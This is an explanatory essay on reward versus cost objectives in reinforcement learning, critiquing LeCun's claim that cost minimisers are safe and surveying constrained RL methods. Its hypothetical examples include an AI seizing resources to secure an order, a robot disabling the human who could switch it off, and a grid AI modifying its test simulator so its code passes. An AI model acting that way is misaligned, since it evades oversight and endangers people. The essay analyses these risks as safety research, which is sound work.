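Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives a harsher example, which he credits to Ralph Strauch. In state i, the agent may stop and take 1 − 1/i, or receive nothing and move on to state i + 1. Stopping brings 0.5 in state 2, 0.9 in state 10 and 0.99 in state 100. An agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough, so the optimal value of every state is 1. No policy is optimal, because stopping always brings less than 1. For the same reason, the optimality equation favours waiting in every state, and an agent that follows it never collects anything.

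No run in either example earns a total reward of more than 1. The problem is that an agent can postpone collecting the reward indefinitely, not that the total is large.

### The asymmetry between rewards and costs

In 1967 David Blackwell published a theorem on what changes when all rewards are non-negative, and in 1966 Strauch proved one for the case where all costs are non-negative. Ross gives short proofs of both for problems with countably many states and finitely many actions in each state.

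According to Blackwell's theorem, when all rewards are non-negative, a policy is optimal if and only if its return satisfies the optimality equation. To see why satisfying the equation is sufficient, suppose it holds. Then taking a different action for one step before resuming the policy does not increase the return. Repeating the argument shows that following another policy for n steps before resuming the original does not increase it either. The rewards after resuming cannot total less than zero, so the other policy's reward over the first n steps is at most the original policy's full return. This is true for every n, so no other policy has a higher return.

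In the one-state example, waiting for ever fails the theorem's condition, because that policy returns 0 while the right-hand side of the equation is max(1, 0) = 1.

By Strauch's theorem, when all costs are non-negative, an agent is optimal if it always minimises the immediate cost plus the optimal cost of what follows. If it does this for n steps and then continues as well as possible, its expected total cost is the optimum. Later costs cannot be negative, so the expected cost of the first n steps is at most the optimum. This holds for every n, so the expected cost of the whole run is also at most the optimum.

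The second proof fails for rewards because the agent may earn all of its reward after the first n steps. For example, an agent that waits for n steps and then stops earns 1 for stopping, however large n is. Ross shows that the greedy policy is still optimal if the expected optimal value of the states it reaches shrinks to zero. The waiting example doesn't meet this condition because that value stays at 1.

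| Test that a policy passes | All rewards non-negative | All costs non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Its own total satisfies the optimality equation | Optimal | May not be optimal |
| It always chooses the best action according to the optimal values | May not be optimal | Optimal |

This is consistent with the equivalence of a reward and its negative, because the two columns describe different tasks, one where the agent can only accumulate gains and one where it can only accumulate losses.

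Strauch's theorem gives costs a real but narrow advantage. The theorem requires the agent to know the optimal costs exactly, and an agent that learns from experience has only estimates. It also guarantees only that the agent minimises the cost as written.

### Where costs go wrong

The remaining entry in the table's cost column has a counterexample as simple as the waiting problem. An agent may pay 1 to leave its state, after which nothing costs anything, or it may wait for free. The best policy is to wait for ever, at a total cost of 0. The policy of paying at once costs 1, and its own cost satisfies the optimality equation, since

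1 = min(0 + 1, 1 + 0)

The first term is the cost of waiting one step and then paying, and the second is the cost of paying now. An agent that considers changing its policy for one step at a time sees no benefit in waiting, because it assumes it will still pay afterwards.

This can trap policy iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the cost of the current policy, changes any action for which a better one exists, and repeats until nothing improves. If it starts with "pay at once" and changes an action only for a strict improvement, it stops immediately with a policy that costs 1 when the optimum is 0. According to Ross, a policy with no strict improvement available is certain to be optimal if the process has a fixed maximum number of steps, or if the sets of states and actions are finite and every alternative action is strictly worse.

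The cost minimiser and the agent that waits for a reward can both delay stopping without immediate penalty. The reward maximiser may wait when it should stop, while the cost minimiser may incur the cost of stopping when it should wait. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that in problems where only stopping has a cost and the agent must eventually stop, the designer has to make the stopping costs negative to give it a reason to stop. This brings back the zero-cost loop in which estimates can support each other.

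Costs have further defects when the agent has infinitely many actions. Suppose an agent has a single state and at every step chooses a cost of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or any later number in that series. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, has the same positive average cost at every step, so its total cost is infinite. An agent that counts its steps can choose 1/1,024, then 1/2,048, and so on, for a total of 1/512. It can make the total arbitrarily small by starting further along the series.

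Feinberg reports that a gap between stationary policies and policies in general can occur for non-negative costs but not for non-negative rewards. The gap arises only in states where the optimal value is zero and no action attains it, as in the example. It does not occur when each state has finitely many actions.

Value iteration can also fail, for example when an agent can choose any number of cost-free steps before it incurs a cost of 1. If it plans ten steps ahead, it can choose a delay of eleven steps and expect no cost. The same happens with a plan of any length, so the estimated cost from the first state stays at 0 for ever, even though every choice eventually leads to a cost of 1.

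The error disappears if the optimality equation is applied once more, to the limit of these estimates. In that limit, the estimate for every delayed payment is 1, so the best choice among them costs 1. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, prove that continuing the iteration beyond its limit in this way, possibly many times, always yields the optimal value in Strauch's model. No computer can carry out this procedure literally. Problems with finitely many states and actions avoid these infinite sets of choices, but the example of paying 1 to leave needs only two states and two actions.

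### Small chances of vast losses

Chance provides another route to an infinite total. Every run may have a finite total while the average over all runs is infinite.

The standard example is the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2ⁿ if this happens on toss n. The game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so its expected value is

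½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. An agent that maximises expected reward would give up any finite amount to play.

Suppose a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and is charged 2ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. The charge cannot fall below zero, but the expected cost is infinite, so an agent that minimises expected cost would accept any finite charge to avoid the game. Stopping the game after 20 tosses, with no charge if none of them is heads, reduces the expected cost to 20. The agent would then pay 19 to avoid a game that costs 16 or less about fifteen times in sixteen. Most of the expected cost comes from rare outcomes, the largest of which is a charge of about a million with a probability of about one in a million.

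The expected total cost can be infinite even if each step costs only 1. Without discounting, this happens if a fault keeps a robot running for 2ⁿ steps with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total can never exceed 100, and its expected value is only about 6.8.

The floor on cost protects the agent from some offers. If the delivery robot expects a total cost of 15, no offer can save it more than 15, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that saving is worth almost nothing. By contrast, an agent whose reward has no ceiling might give up its parcel for a one-in-a-billion chance of a sufficiently large prize. But the floor gives less protection when the expected total cost is large. If the robot expects a cost of 30 billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of reducing it to zero is worth 30.

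The floor gives no protection against threats. Suppose someone demands the robot's parcel, which would cost it 5 to give up, and threatens to impose a cost of L if it refuses. If the robot estimates that the threat has a probability p of coming true, giving in lowers its expected cost whenever pL is more than 5. At a probability of one in a billion, a threatened cost of 6 billion is enough, and the person making the threat can easily name a larger number. The robot could resist every such threat only if its estimate of p fell at least as fast as L rose.

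A ceiling on the total cost would limit the threat. If the robot's total cannot exceed 100, it gives in only when it considers the threat at least 5 percent likely to come true. Rewards with a floor at zero and no ceiling leave an agent more exposed to offers than to threats, because nobody can threaten to take away more than the agent expected to earn, but someone can promise it any amount.

An agent may still take large risks when its total reward is bounded above and below, as one of Ross's gambling problems shows. A gambler tries to reach a target fortune before going broke and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and nothing otherwise, so the total always lies between 0 and 1. If each bet wins with a probability below one half, the best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything or, if less is enough, only the amount needed to reach the target in one win. With 5 units, a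 target of 10 and a 40 percent chance of winning each bet, bold play succeeds 40 percent of the time, while betting one unit at a time succeeds less than 12 percent.

Ross also considers a version with a cost, in which the gambler wants to minimise the expected time to reach the target and may work for money only when broke. Bold play is again the best strategy. If the gambler may work at any time, the best strategy is to work and never bet. The gambler becomes cautious because there is a safer way to reach the target, not because the objective changes from reward to cost.

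### de Blanc's theorem on unbounded utilities

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a broad class of methods for assigning probabilities cannot make vast gains and losses sufficiently unlikely. In his setup, an agent acts by giving its environment a whole number, and the environment returns another whole number. The agent has seen a finite number of these inputs and outputs. Its utility, the number whose expected value it maximises, depends on the next output.

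The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits what it has seen.
- Every hypothesis has a positive probability, and these probabilities never fall below some positive computable function.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least as great as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every action is undefined. The probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function, but some short programs produce outputs that outgrow every computable function. The products of probability and utility therefore do not shrink towards zero, so their sum does not converge. A computable utility function has a well-defined expected value in this setting only if it is bounded above and below.

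Because the third assumption does not depend on the sign, the theorem also covers a cost that is bounded below but not above. All the terms in the expected cost are then non-negative, so the sum is infinite for every action. Paying the person who makes the threat and refusing to pay both have infinite expected cost, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

The theorem depends on the agent giving every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability. A robot whose model contains a fixed, finite set of possible outcomes has a largest possible cost, so its expected costs are finite. It may still give in to a threat if that largest cost is high enough.

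## The argument that a cost minimiser is safe because cost cannot fall below zero

An agent whose cost has a lower limit can turn down some offers that an agent with unlimited reward would accept. Yann LeCun uses the same limit to argue much more broadly that machines built to minimise costs will not run out of control.

### LeCun's post

LeCun made the argument in a short Twitter post written as an exchange between "doomers" and engineers. The doomers fear that a machine designed to maximise utility will inevitably diverge. The engineers reply that they design only machines that minimise costs, that "Cost functions have a lower bound at zero", and that minimising a cost cannot cause divergence unless the designer is really stupid. LeCun published the post no later than 15 June 2024, the date that the index of the forum LessWrong gives for a discussion of it by the user tailcalled.

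The post skips some steps. With these filled in, the argument is:

1. A machine runs out of control only if its objective has no limit, so that it can always do better by doing more.
2. Engineers build only machines that minimise costs.
3. A cost cannot fall below zero.
4. A machine whose cost is already close to zero therefore has little to gain from drastic action.

The argument is most convincing for a machine with a small job and a competent designer. In a 2019 online exchange, which Ben Pace reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that a coffee-fetching robot's drive to preserve itself would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. He added that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. The exception for stupidity in the later post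 plausibly refers to the same mistake. On this reading, a sensible cost function covers the job and the obvious harms, the machine brings the cost close to zero by ordinary means, and seizing power would reduce it very little further.

If every adjustment to a machine lowers its cost, and the cost cannot go below zero, then the cost must approach some limit, whereas a reward with no ceiling need not. Engineers often use "diverge" for numbers that grow without limit during training, so in that sense the post is nearly right. But whether the machine is safe depends on how it lowers the cost.

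### Which machines minimise costs

The second premise is false as a description of the field, because most reinforcement learning maximises expected reward. For example, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines an optimal policy as one that achieves the maximum average reward. LeCun may have been thinking of the machines he proposes rather than existing ones. In his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), three months before tailcalled's discussion, he called for systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe", and his design for them chooses actions by minimising a cost.

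If the reward for an endless task has an upper limit, a designer can rewrite it as an equivalent cost that cannot fall below zero, without changing the machine. The fact that a machine's cost cannot fall below zero therefore does not distinguish safe machines from the ones that worry people who fear an AI catastrophe.

Some systems use both objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours, and a network learns a reward function that predicts their choices. The network learns by minimising a loss, a measure of prediction error that cannot fall below zero. An agent then learns to maximise the reward the network assigns.

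Marklund and colleagues give an example in which the first stage goes as well as it can and the agent still does as badly as possible. An agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds one time in a hundred. When an attempt succeeds, the agent enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, from which it can move on to a goal worth 100 before returning to the common state. One round takes 102 steps on average and brings a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the agent instead stays in the intermediate state for ever, it receives −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

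Someone comparing behaviours may prefer one that ends in the intermediate state because that state leads to the goal. The network can wrongly learn that the state is rewarding in itself. If it gives that state a reward of 5 instead of −1, staying there earns 5 per step, while going round earns only about 1.03, so the agent stays. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens even with unlimited data if people judge each move by its reward plus the value of what follows and their comparisons link all the states. The network then has the lowest possible loss and predicts people's choices well, but an agent that maximises its rewards gets the worst result available.

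### A floor that the agent cannot reach

The same task shows that a cost can have a floor that no policy can reach on average. Suppose the designer defines the cost as 100 minus the true reward, so that it is 0 at the goal, 100 for waiting and 101 in the intermediate state. The cost cannot fall below zero, but even the best policy averages about 99 per step because the agent can visit the goal only about once in a hundred steps.

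The cost in LeCun's own design need not have a lower bound. The 2022 paper that sets out the design, quoted in Byrnes's *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, associates pleasure with "low or negative" values of the cost.

Where cost has a floor, tailcalled expects many practical costs to stay above it, because desirable outcomes conflict or compete for limited resources. An agent whose cost is still above the floor may find money, computing power or influence useful for lowering that cost, just as a reward maximiser may find them useful for gaining reward. Researchers call it instrumental convergence when the same means are useful for very different goals.

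Even a cost that can come as close to zero as anyone likes may give an agent a reason to keep acquiring resources. Suppose that the expected cost of an undetected mistake is e⁻ˣ, where x is the amount of resources the agent spends on checking its work. Each further unit cuts the cost by about 63 percent but never to zero. The cost settles towards a limit, as the mathematics promises, while x grows without limit. If the designer charges a price p for each unit of resources, the agent minimises

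e⁻ˣ + px

and stops at x = ln(1/p). A price of 0.001 holds it to about 6.9 units, and a price of one in a million to about 13.8.

This supports LeCun's confidence in safeguard terms, since a tiny penalty is enough here to reduce an unlimited demand to a small one. The result depends on how quickly the benefit of checking declines. If the cost were 1/(1 + x), a penalty of one millionth per unit would allow 999 units. The penalty must also apply to every resource the agent might use.

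tailcalled makes a further objection, that the real distinction is between convex problems, in which every local optimum is also a global one, and non-convex problems. Convexity helps a training algorithm to find the lowest cost. It has less to do with whether the lowest cost is safe: e⁻ˣ is convex, and without a price the demand for resources still has no limit.

### An order for 1,000 paperclips

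Suppose a factory's AI receives an order for 1,000 paperclips, with a cost of 1 if the order fails and 0 if it succeeds. Plan A is to make the paperclips, count them and ship them, which fails once in a thousand orders. Plan B is to do the same, then seize buildings, computers and guards in order to keep checking and protecting the order. It fails once in a million. The expected costs are

Plan A: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

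Plan B: 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001

An agent that exactly minimises expected cost will choose plan B, even though plan A's expected cost is already within 0.001 of zero. It will choose plan A only if the designer has assigned plan B's extra resources a cost greater than 0.000999, the difference between the two plans' expected costs.

The example adapts one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI is told to make exactly one million paperclips. Bostrom pointed out that the AI would never be completely certain it had succeeded, so it could always use more resources to check. The same applies to LeCun's coffee robot if it is only 99.9 percent sure that the coffee has reached the right person.

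Premise 4 is correct that the agent has little left to gain, but an exact minimiser pursues any gain, however small, unless something else in its objective outweighs it. Multiplying every cost by a million would change none of its choices, although plan B would then save 999. Its choice depends on how the saving compares with the cost of the resources and the risks of the plan. An agent that accepted any plan with an expected cost below 0.01 could keep to plan A, but it would be meeting a target instead of seeking the minimum.

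### When a takeover might fail

Plan B looks good only because the agent can carry it out safely. In the 2019 debate, the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that attacking people would be a poor plan for any robot that is not omnipotent, because they might retaliate or build other robots for protection. Suppose people stop the AI's attempt to seize resources with probability q, and the order then fails. The expected cost of plan B becomes

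q + (1 − q) × 0.000001

This is lower than plan A's expected cost only if q is below about 0.000999, so the AI would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure of getting away with it.

A limit on how good the result can be does help in this case, because a takeover cannot give the AI with a single order a better result than completing the order. An AI that received a reward of 1 for every paperclip, with no upper limit, would give up a guaranteed reward of 1,000 for a one percent chance of the trillion that a takeover might yield.

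The protection weakens as the job gets harder. Suppose the task is to find a cure for a disease, with a cost of 0 for success and 1 for failure, and the best modest plan fails half the time. A takeover that would let the AI run every laboratory might fail 40 percent of the time, and the AI would prefer it. Under these costs, the AI prefers any drastic plan that is more likely to succeed than the best modest one, unless the cost function also penalises the drastic plan's other effects. LeCun and Zador are therefore right about jobs that ordinary methods complete more reliably than any attempt to gain control could, but their critics are right about jobs where ordinary methods often fail and about agents capable enough to gain control at almost no risk.

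Greater capability could shift the comparison either way, because it makes a takeover more likely to succeed but also improves the modest plan and makes the AI more confident that the order is complete. Gaining control also does not always require violence. Zador suggested that an omnipotent robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. A real agent might have quieter options that carry less risk than an attack, such as copying itself to another computer.

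### Power-seeking under costs

Russell's example in the debate was a small MDP in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would switch the agent off. The same is true if the agent instead receives a cost of 1 for failing to deliver the coffee. If the human would switch the agent off with a probability of 0.01, pressing the button reduces the expected cost by 0.01. Adding a cost of more than 0.01 for pressing the button removes the incentive, and LeCun had this kind of safeguard in mind. Russell claimed only that the incentive arises without anyone building in a desire for power or survival.

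Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They took a reward function and considered every way of reassigning its values among the states. If one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that a second action would leave, and possibly more, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. Being switched off usually leaves very few options, so most reassignments favour staying on.

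Suppose a cost-minimising robot can move to the kitchen, to the hall or into an "off" state, and must then stay there forever. The three states have costs of 0, 0.5 and 1 per step, in some order. "Off" has the lowest cost in only two of the six possible orders, so the robot would stay on in the other four. With 99 rooms, an "off" state and 100 different costs, it would stay on in 99 percent of the orders.

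The theorem about rewards also holds for a cost c between 0 and 1, because the policy that minimises c also maximises a reward of 1 − c. Reassigning the costs among the states reassigns these rewards in the same way, so the same number of assignments favour staying on. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a state that has its own reward and that the agent never leaves, so the equivalence does not depend on when an episode ends.

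The theorem counts every reassignment equally, but a designer chooses one deliberately. If being off costs 0 per step and every room costs something, the robot always minimises its cost by being off, much as the delivery robot did by entering the pit. The coffee robot continues to incur a cost after it is off, because the coffee is still undelivered. The cost that the designer assigns after shutdown matters more here than whether cost has a lower bound.

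The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see the whole state, and an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, acknowledged that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They extended the result to other ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's objective can redirect its behaviour in the right way. In an essay on reward from the same year, Turner argued that a trained policy may not pursue its reward at all. The theorem describes what most objectives would favour, so it is weak evidence about what any particular trained system will do.

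### Catastrophe with a bounded reward

LeCun's first premise links disaster to an unbounded objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a disaster can occur even when the designer's true reward always lies between −1 and 1. That reward can be written as a cost, 1 minus the true reward, which lies between 0 and 2.

In their model, the designer has a true reward r\* for every possible outcome but cannot write it down exactly, so they give the agent a proxy r̂. The agent learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions score only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about. The researchers call such objectives consequentialist. The proxy has a highest-ranked outcome, so it is not open-ended either.

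The researchers define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is a policy that contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The best expected true reward that such a policy can achieve is called the contemporary value, V₀.

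The other baseline is a capable agent that maximises a reward function containing no such information, for example an untrained network that scores camera images. The agent would rearrange the world to get a high score, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. The best expected true reward is then the primordial value, V̄, and the standard deviation of the true reward is σ̄. Marklund and colleagues consider situations where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is well above them. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. A catastrophe can therefore occur near the middle of the reward's range, far from its minimum of −1.

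Their first theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the proxy must carry to avoid catastrophe. It assumes that

- the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy exactly,
- the designer fixes the proxy without knowing the environment,
- knowing which outcomes the agent can bring about reveals nothing about which ones are good, and
- the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

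Under these conditions, keeping the expected true reward at V† or above requires

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, p is the largest average probability, across environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far apart two probabilities are.

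A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and circumstances that the designer cannot foresee will make only one group attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Any group may turn out to be the attainable one, so the proxy needs to rank a safe outcome first in many of them. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, doing this half the time takes about 4 bits per group, so the whole proxy needs about 4 million bits.

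Four million bits is only half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The researchers are pessimistic because they expect far larger numbers. In their example of an AI that maintains software, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, and specifying one might take terabytes. Each particular record is so unlikely to be attainable that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. These sizes are illustrative, not measured. The theorem establishes how the requirement grows much more firmly than how large it is in practice.

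The assumption of independent rewards is also restrictive, because it prevents the agent from learning anything about one outcome from another. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The formula is the same except that p now refers to cells. If each policy always leads to a single outcome, and the outcomes in each cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, this kind of generalisation does not reduce the requirement. People's preferences probably have more structure than this, such as a dislike of injury that applies to nearly every outcome. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to later work.

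Their third theorem concerns an agent with limited capabilities. The agent maximises a multiple λ of the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from the policies that looked best before anyone knew the environment or the true reward. A larger λ means stronger optimisation. If there is some chance that some of those policies are really better than others, then for any positive number of bits, some proxy within that allowance, combined with some value of λ, improves on V₀. The researchers call this Goldilocks' law.

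Suppose an agent has a million policies that look equally good beforehand. Of these, 100,000 are useful, with a proxy cost of 0.95 and a true reward of 1. One is disastrous, with a proxy cost of 0 and a true reward of −1. The rest have a proxy cost of 1 and a true reward of 0. The proxy reward is 1 minus the proxy cost, and the penalised agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward).

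| λ | Chance of the disastrous policy | Chance of a useful policy | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 10.9% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 15.2% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.06% | −1.00 |

Only the disastrous policy reaches zero cost. Moderate optimisation makes useful policies more likely while the disastrous one is still improbable, but strong optimisation nearly always finds the disastrous one. The law guarantees that some proxy and some λ bring an improvement, which may be tiny, but it does not help a designer find them.

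Developers already limit optimisation in two similar ways, by keeping a language model close to the model its earlier training produced and by stopping reinforcement learning early. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning people's preferences as it works. Their theorems do not cover this case because they assume a proxy fixed in advance. They also acknowledge that systems deployed with frozen parameters do not explicitly optimise an objective, though such systems might behave as if they did.

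### Removing whatever generates the cost

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages, which cannot be negative, and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because sensor readings cross a safety threshold and trigger a protective shutdown. The AI loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The number of outages falls towards zero, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

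The philosopher R. N. Smart described an extreme case of the same kind in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Karl Popper had proposed that public policy should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. A ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a duty to use it, because nobody would be left to suffer. Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and took the case as a reason to reject the principle.

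Suppose a hospital robot incurs a cost of 1 for every hour that a patient spends in pain. With good care, the ten patients on its ward spend a total of five hours a day in pain, so the daily cost is 5, while an empty ward would reduce it to zero. The robot therefore does best by emptying the ward, whether by discharging the patients or killing them, and because cost cannot fall below zero, no treatment can do better.

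Rewarding the robot for every hour without pain would reverse its preference. Good care would then earn 240 − 5 = 235 a day and an empty ward nothing. Besides changing the sign, the new objective adds 24 a day for each patient, and the robot can affect the number of patients. Adding a constant to each step had a similar effect on the delivery robot, which could affect the number of steps. But under the new objective, the robot could earn more by filling the ward with healthy people and never letting them leave. Simon Knutsson (2019) makes a related point about ethics in *The World Destruction Argument*. Someone who maximises happiness minus suffering might also have to kill everyone if happier beings would replace them, so Smart's case does not favour maximising over minimising.

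A designer could keep the cost and add a penalty of 24 a day for every patient who leaves before recovering, which would raise the empty ward's cost to 240. But the designer has to think of this beforehand. Byrnes considers it an open technical problem to write any cost that gives strong reason to expect that an AI capable of human-level research would be controllable or benevolent.

In the 2019 debate, LeCun answered that designers need a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen behaviour appears. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this history supported his own side, because Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers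 can usually patch any particular failure once they know about it, but likewise argue that there are too many to exclude in advance. Facebook could correct its objective because it still controlled the system after the mistake, whereas if an AI used a weapon like the one in Smart's example, nobody would be left to add the missing term.

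## Maximising reward under a limit on expected cost

The floor on cost in LeCun's argument limits how good a result can be. Someone who worries about harm would rather limit how bad it can be. The usual way to do this in reinforcement learning is the constrained MDP (CMDP), with its separate reward and cost. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The designer asks for a policy π that will

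maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the policy's expected total reward, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the cost limit. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit.

Costs in a CMDP are usually non-negative, but the lower bound of zero matters less here than in LeCun's argument. A robot that only minimised how often it bumped into pedestrians could stay in the depot forever. In a CMDP, the reward gives it a reason to go out, and once its expected cost is below the limit d, it gains nothing by lowering the cost further.

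### Two routes to the door

Suppose the delivery robot can take a fast route through a crowded square, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 for bumping into people. A slow route round the square has a reward of 6 and no cost. The cost limit is 1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, then

J_r = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

J_c = 4p

The expected cost stays within the limit if p is at most 1/4. The best policy therefore takes the fast route a quarter of the time, which gives an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1.

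This policy has to randomise, because always taking the fast route breaks the limit and always taking the slow one earns only 6. By contrast, an ordinary discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice whenever it is in the same state.

The limit applies only to the average cost over runs. One run in four has a cost of 4, which is four times the limit. A policy that has no cost in 999 of every 1,000 runs and a cost of 1,000 in the other would also meet the limit.

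A larger reward does not raise the limit, however. If the fast route gave a reward of a million, the robot would still take it only a quarter of the time, because its average cost cannot exceed 1. An agent with a single unbounded reward could incur a higher average cost if the reward were large enough.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ is that price, and the agent maximises

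L = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

If we leave out the constant λd, the fast route is now worth 10 − 4λ to the robot and the slow route is worth 6. The robot should always take the fast route if λ is below 1 and the slow one if λ is above 1. The right multiplier is 1, where the two routes are worth the same. It also measures how much the expected reward would rise if the limit were raised by 1. Raising d from 1 to 2 would let the robot take the fast route half the time and earn 8 on average, which is 1 more than before.

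The designer seldom knows the right multiplier beforehand, so the training program looks for it:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η is a small positive number.
4. Repeat.

Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at zero, and the robot always switches at once to the better route, choosing the slow one in a tie. It takes the fast route four times in a row while λ rises through 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.2. It then takes the slow route three times while λ falls back to 0.9, and the fast route once more, which returns λ to 1.2. From then on, it repeats this cycle of three slow runs and one fast run. The average over the cycle is exactly the best policy, but the robot's policy at any one moment is to always take the same route. If training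 stops when that is the fast route, the robot's expected cost will be 4.

A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, but it can still swing back and forth. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising. By the time the cost has come down to the limit, λ is at its highest and pushes the cost well below it. If small steps adjust p and λ at rates a and b, then

dp/dt = a(4 − 4λ), dλ/dt = b(4p − 1)

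Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −16ab(p − 1/4)

This is the equation for a weight on a spring without friction. As long as p stays between 0 and 1 and λ stays positive, p swings around 1/4 and never settles. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the practical result as unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is small and excessive caution once it grows large.

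### Constrained policy optimisation and PID multipliers

In 2017 Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which applies the limit directly in each update instead of relying on a multiplier that adjusts over many updates. CPO uses runs of the current policy to predict the reward and cost of similar policies. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet the limit and lie within a small distance δ of the current one, because the predictions are reliable only for similar policies. If no policy within that distance meets the limit, CPO takes a step that lowers the cost.

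The method comes with a guarantee about the cost of each new policy. In the notation of Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, it has the form

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + A × √(2δ) × γ/(1 − γ)²

where A is the largest expected extra cost, in any state, of following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the number multiplying A is about 1,400, so the guarantee allows large violations. It also ignores errors in the estimates. CPO needs expensive calculations for each update, and Belouadah and colleagues cite tests from 2019 in which simpler methods did about as well or better.

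Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) kept the multiplier but adjusted it with a proportional, integral and derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering. The ordinary multiplier is the integral part, because it adds up past excesses over the limit. The proportional part responds to the present excess, and the derivative part to how fast the cost is changing.

The proportional part supplies the friction that the spring lacked. If the robot's price is λ + k(4p − 1) for some positive k, the equation for p becomes

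d²p/dt² = −16ab(p − 1/4) − 16ak × dp/dt

The new term opposes the movement of p, so the swings die out and p settles at 1/4.

CSPO, the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, adds a similar correction, but only while the policy exceeds the limit. It also allows for how sharply the cost responds to a change in the policy. Let g be the excess over the limit and s the size of the cost's gradient, meaning how much the cost changes per unit of change in the network's parameters. The nearest safe policy is then roughly g/s away. With an excess of 5, the distance is 0.1 if s is 50, and 1 if s is 5. CSPO's price for cost is

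λ + αg/s²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess to remove in one go. The correction disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

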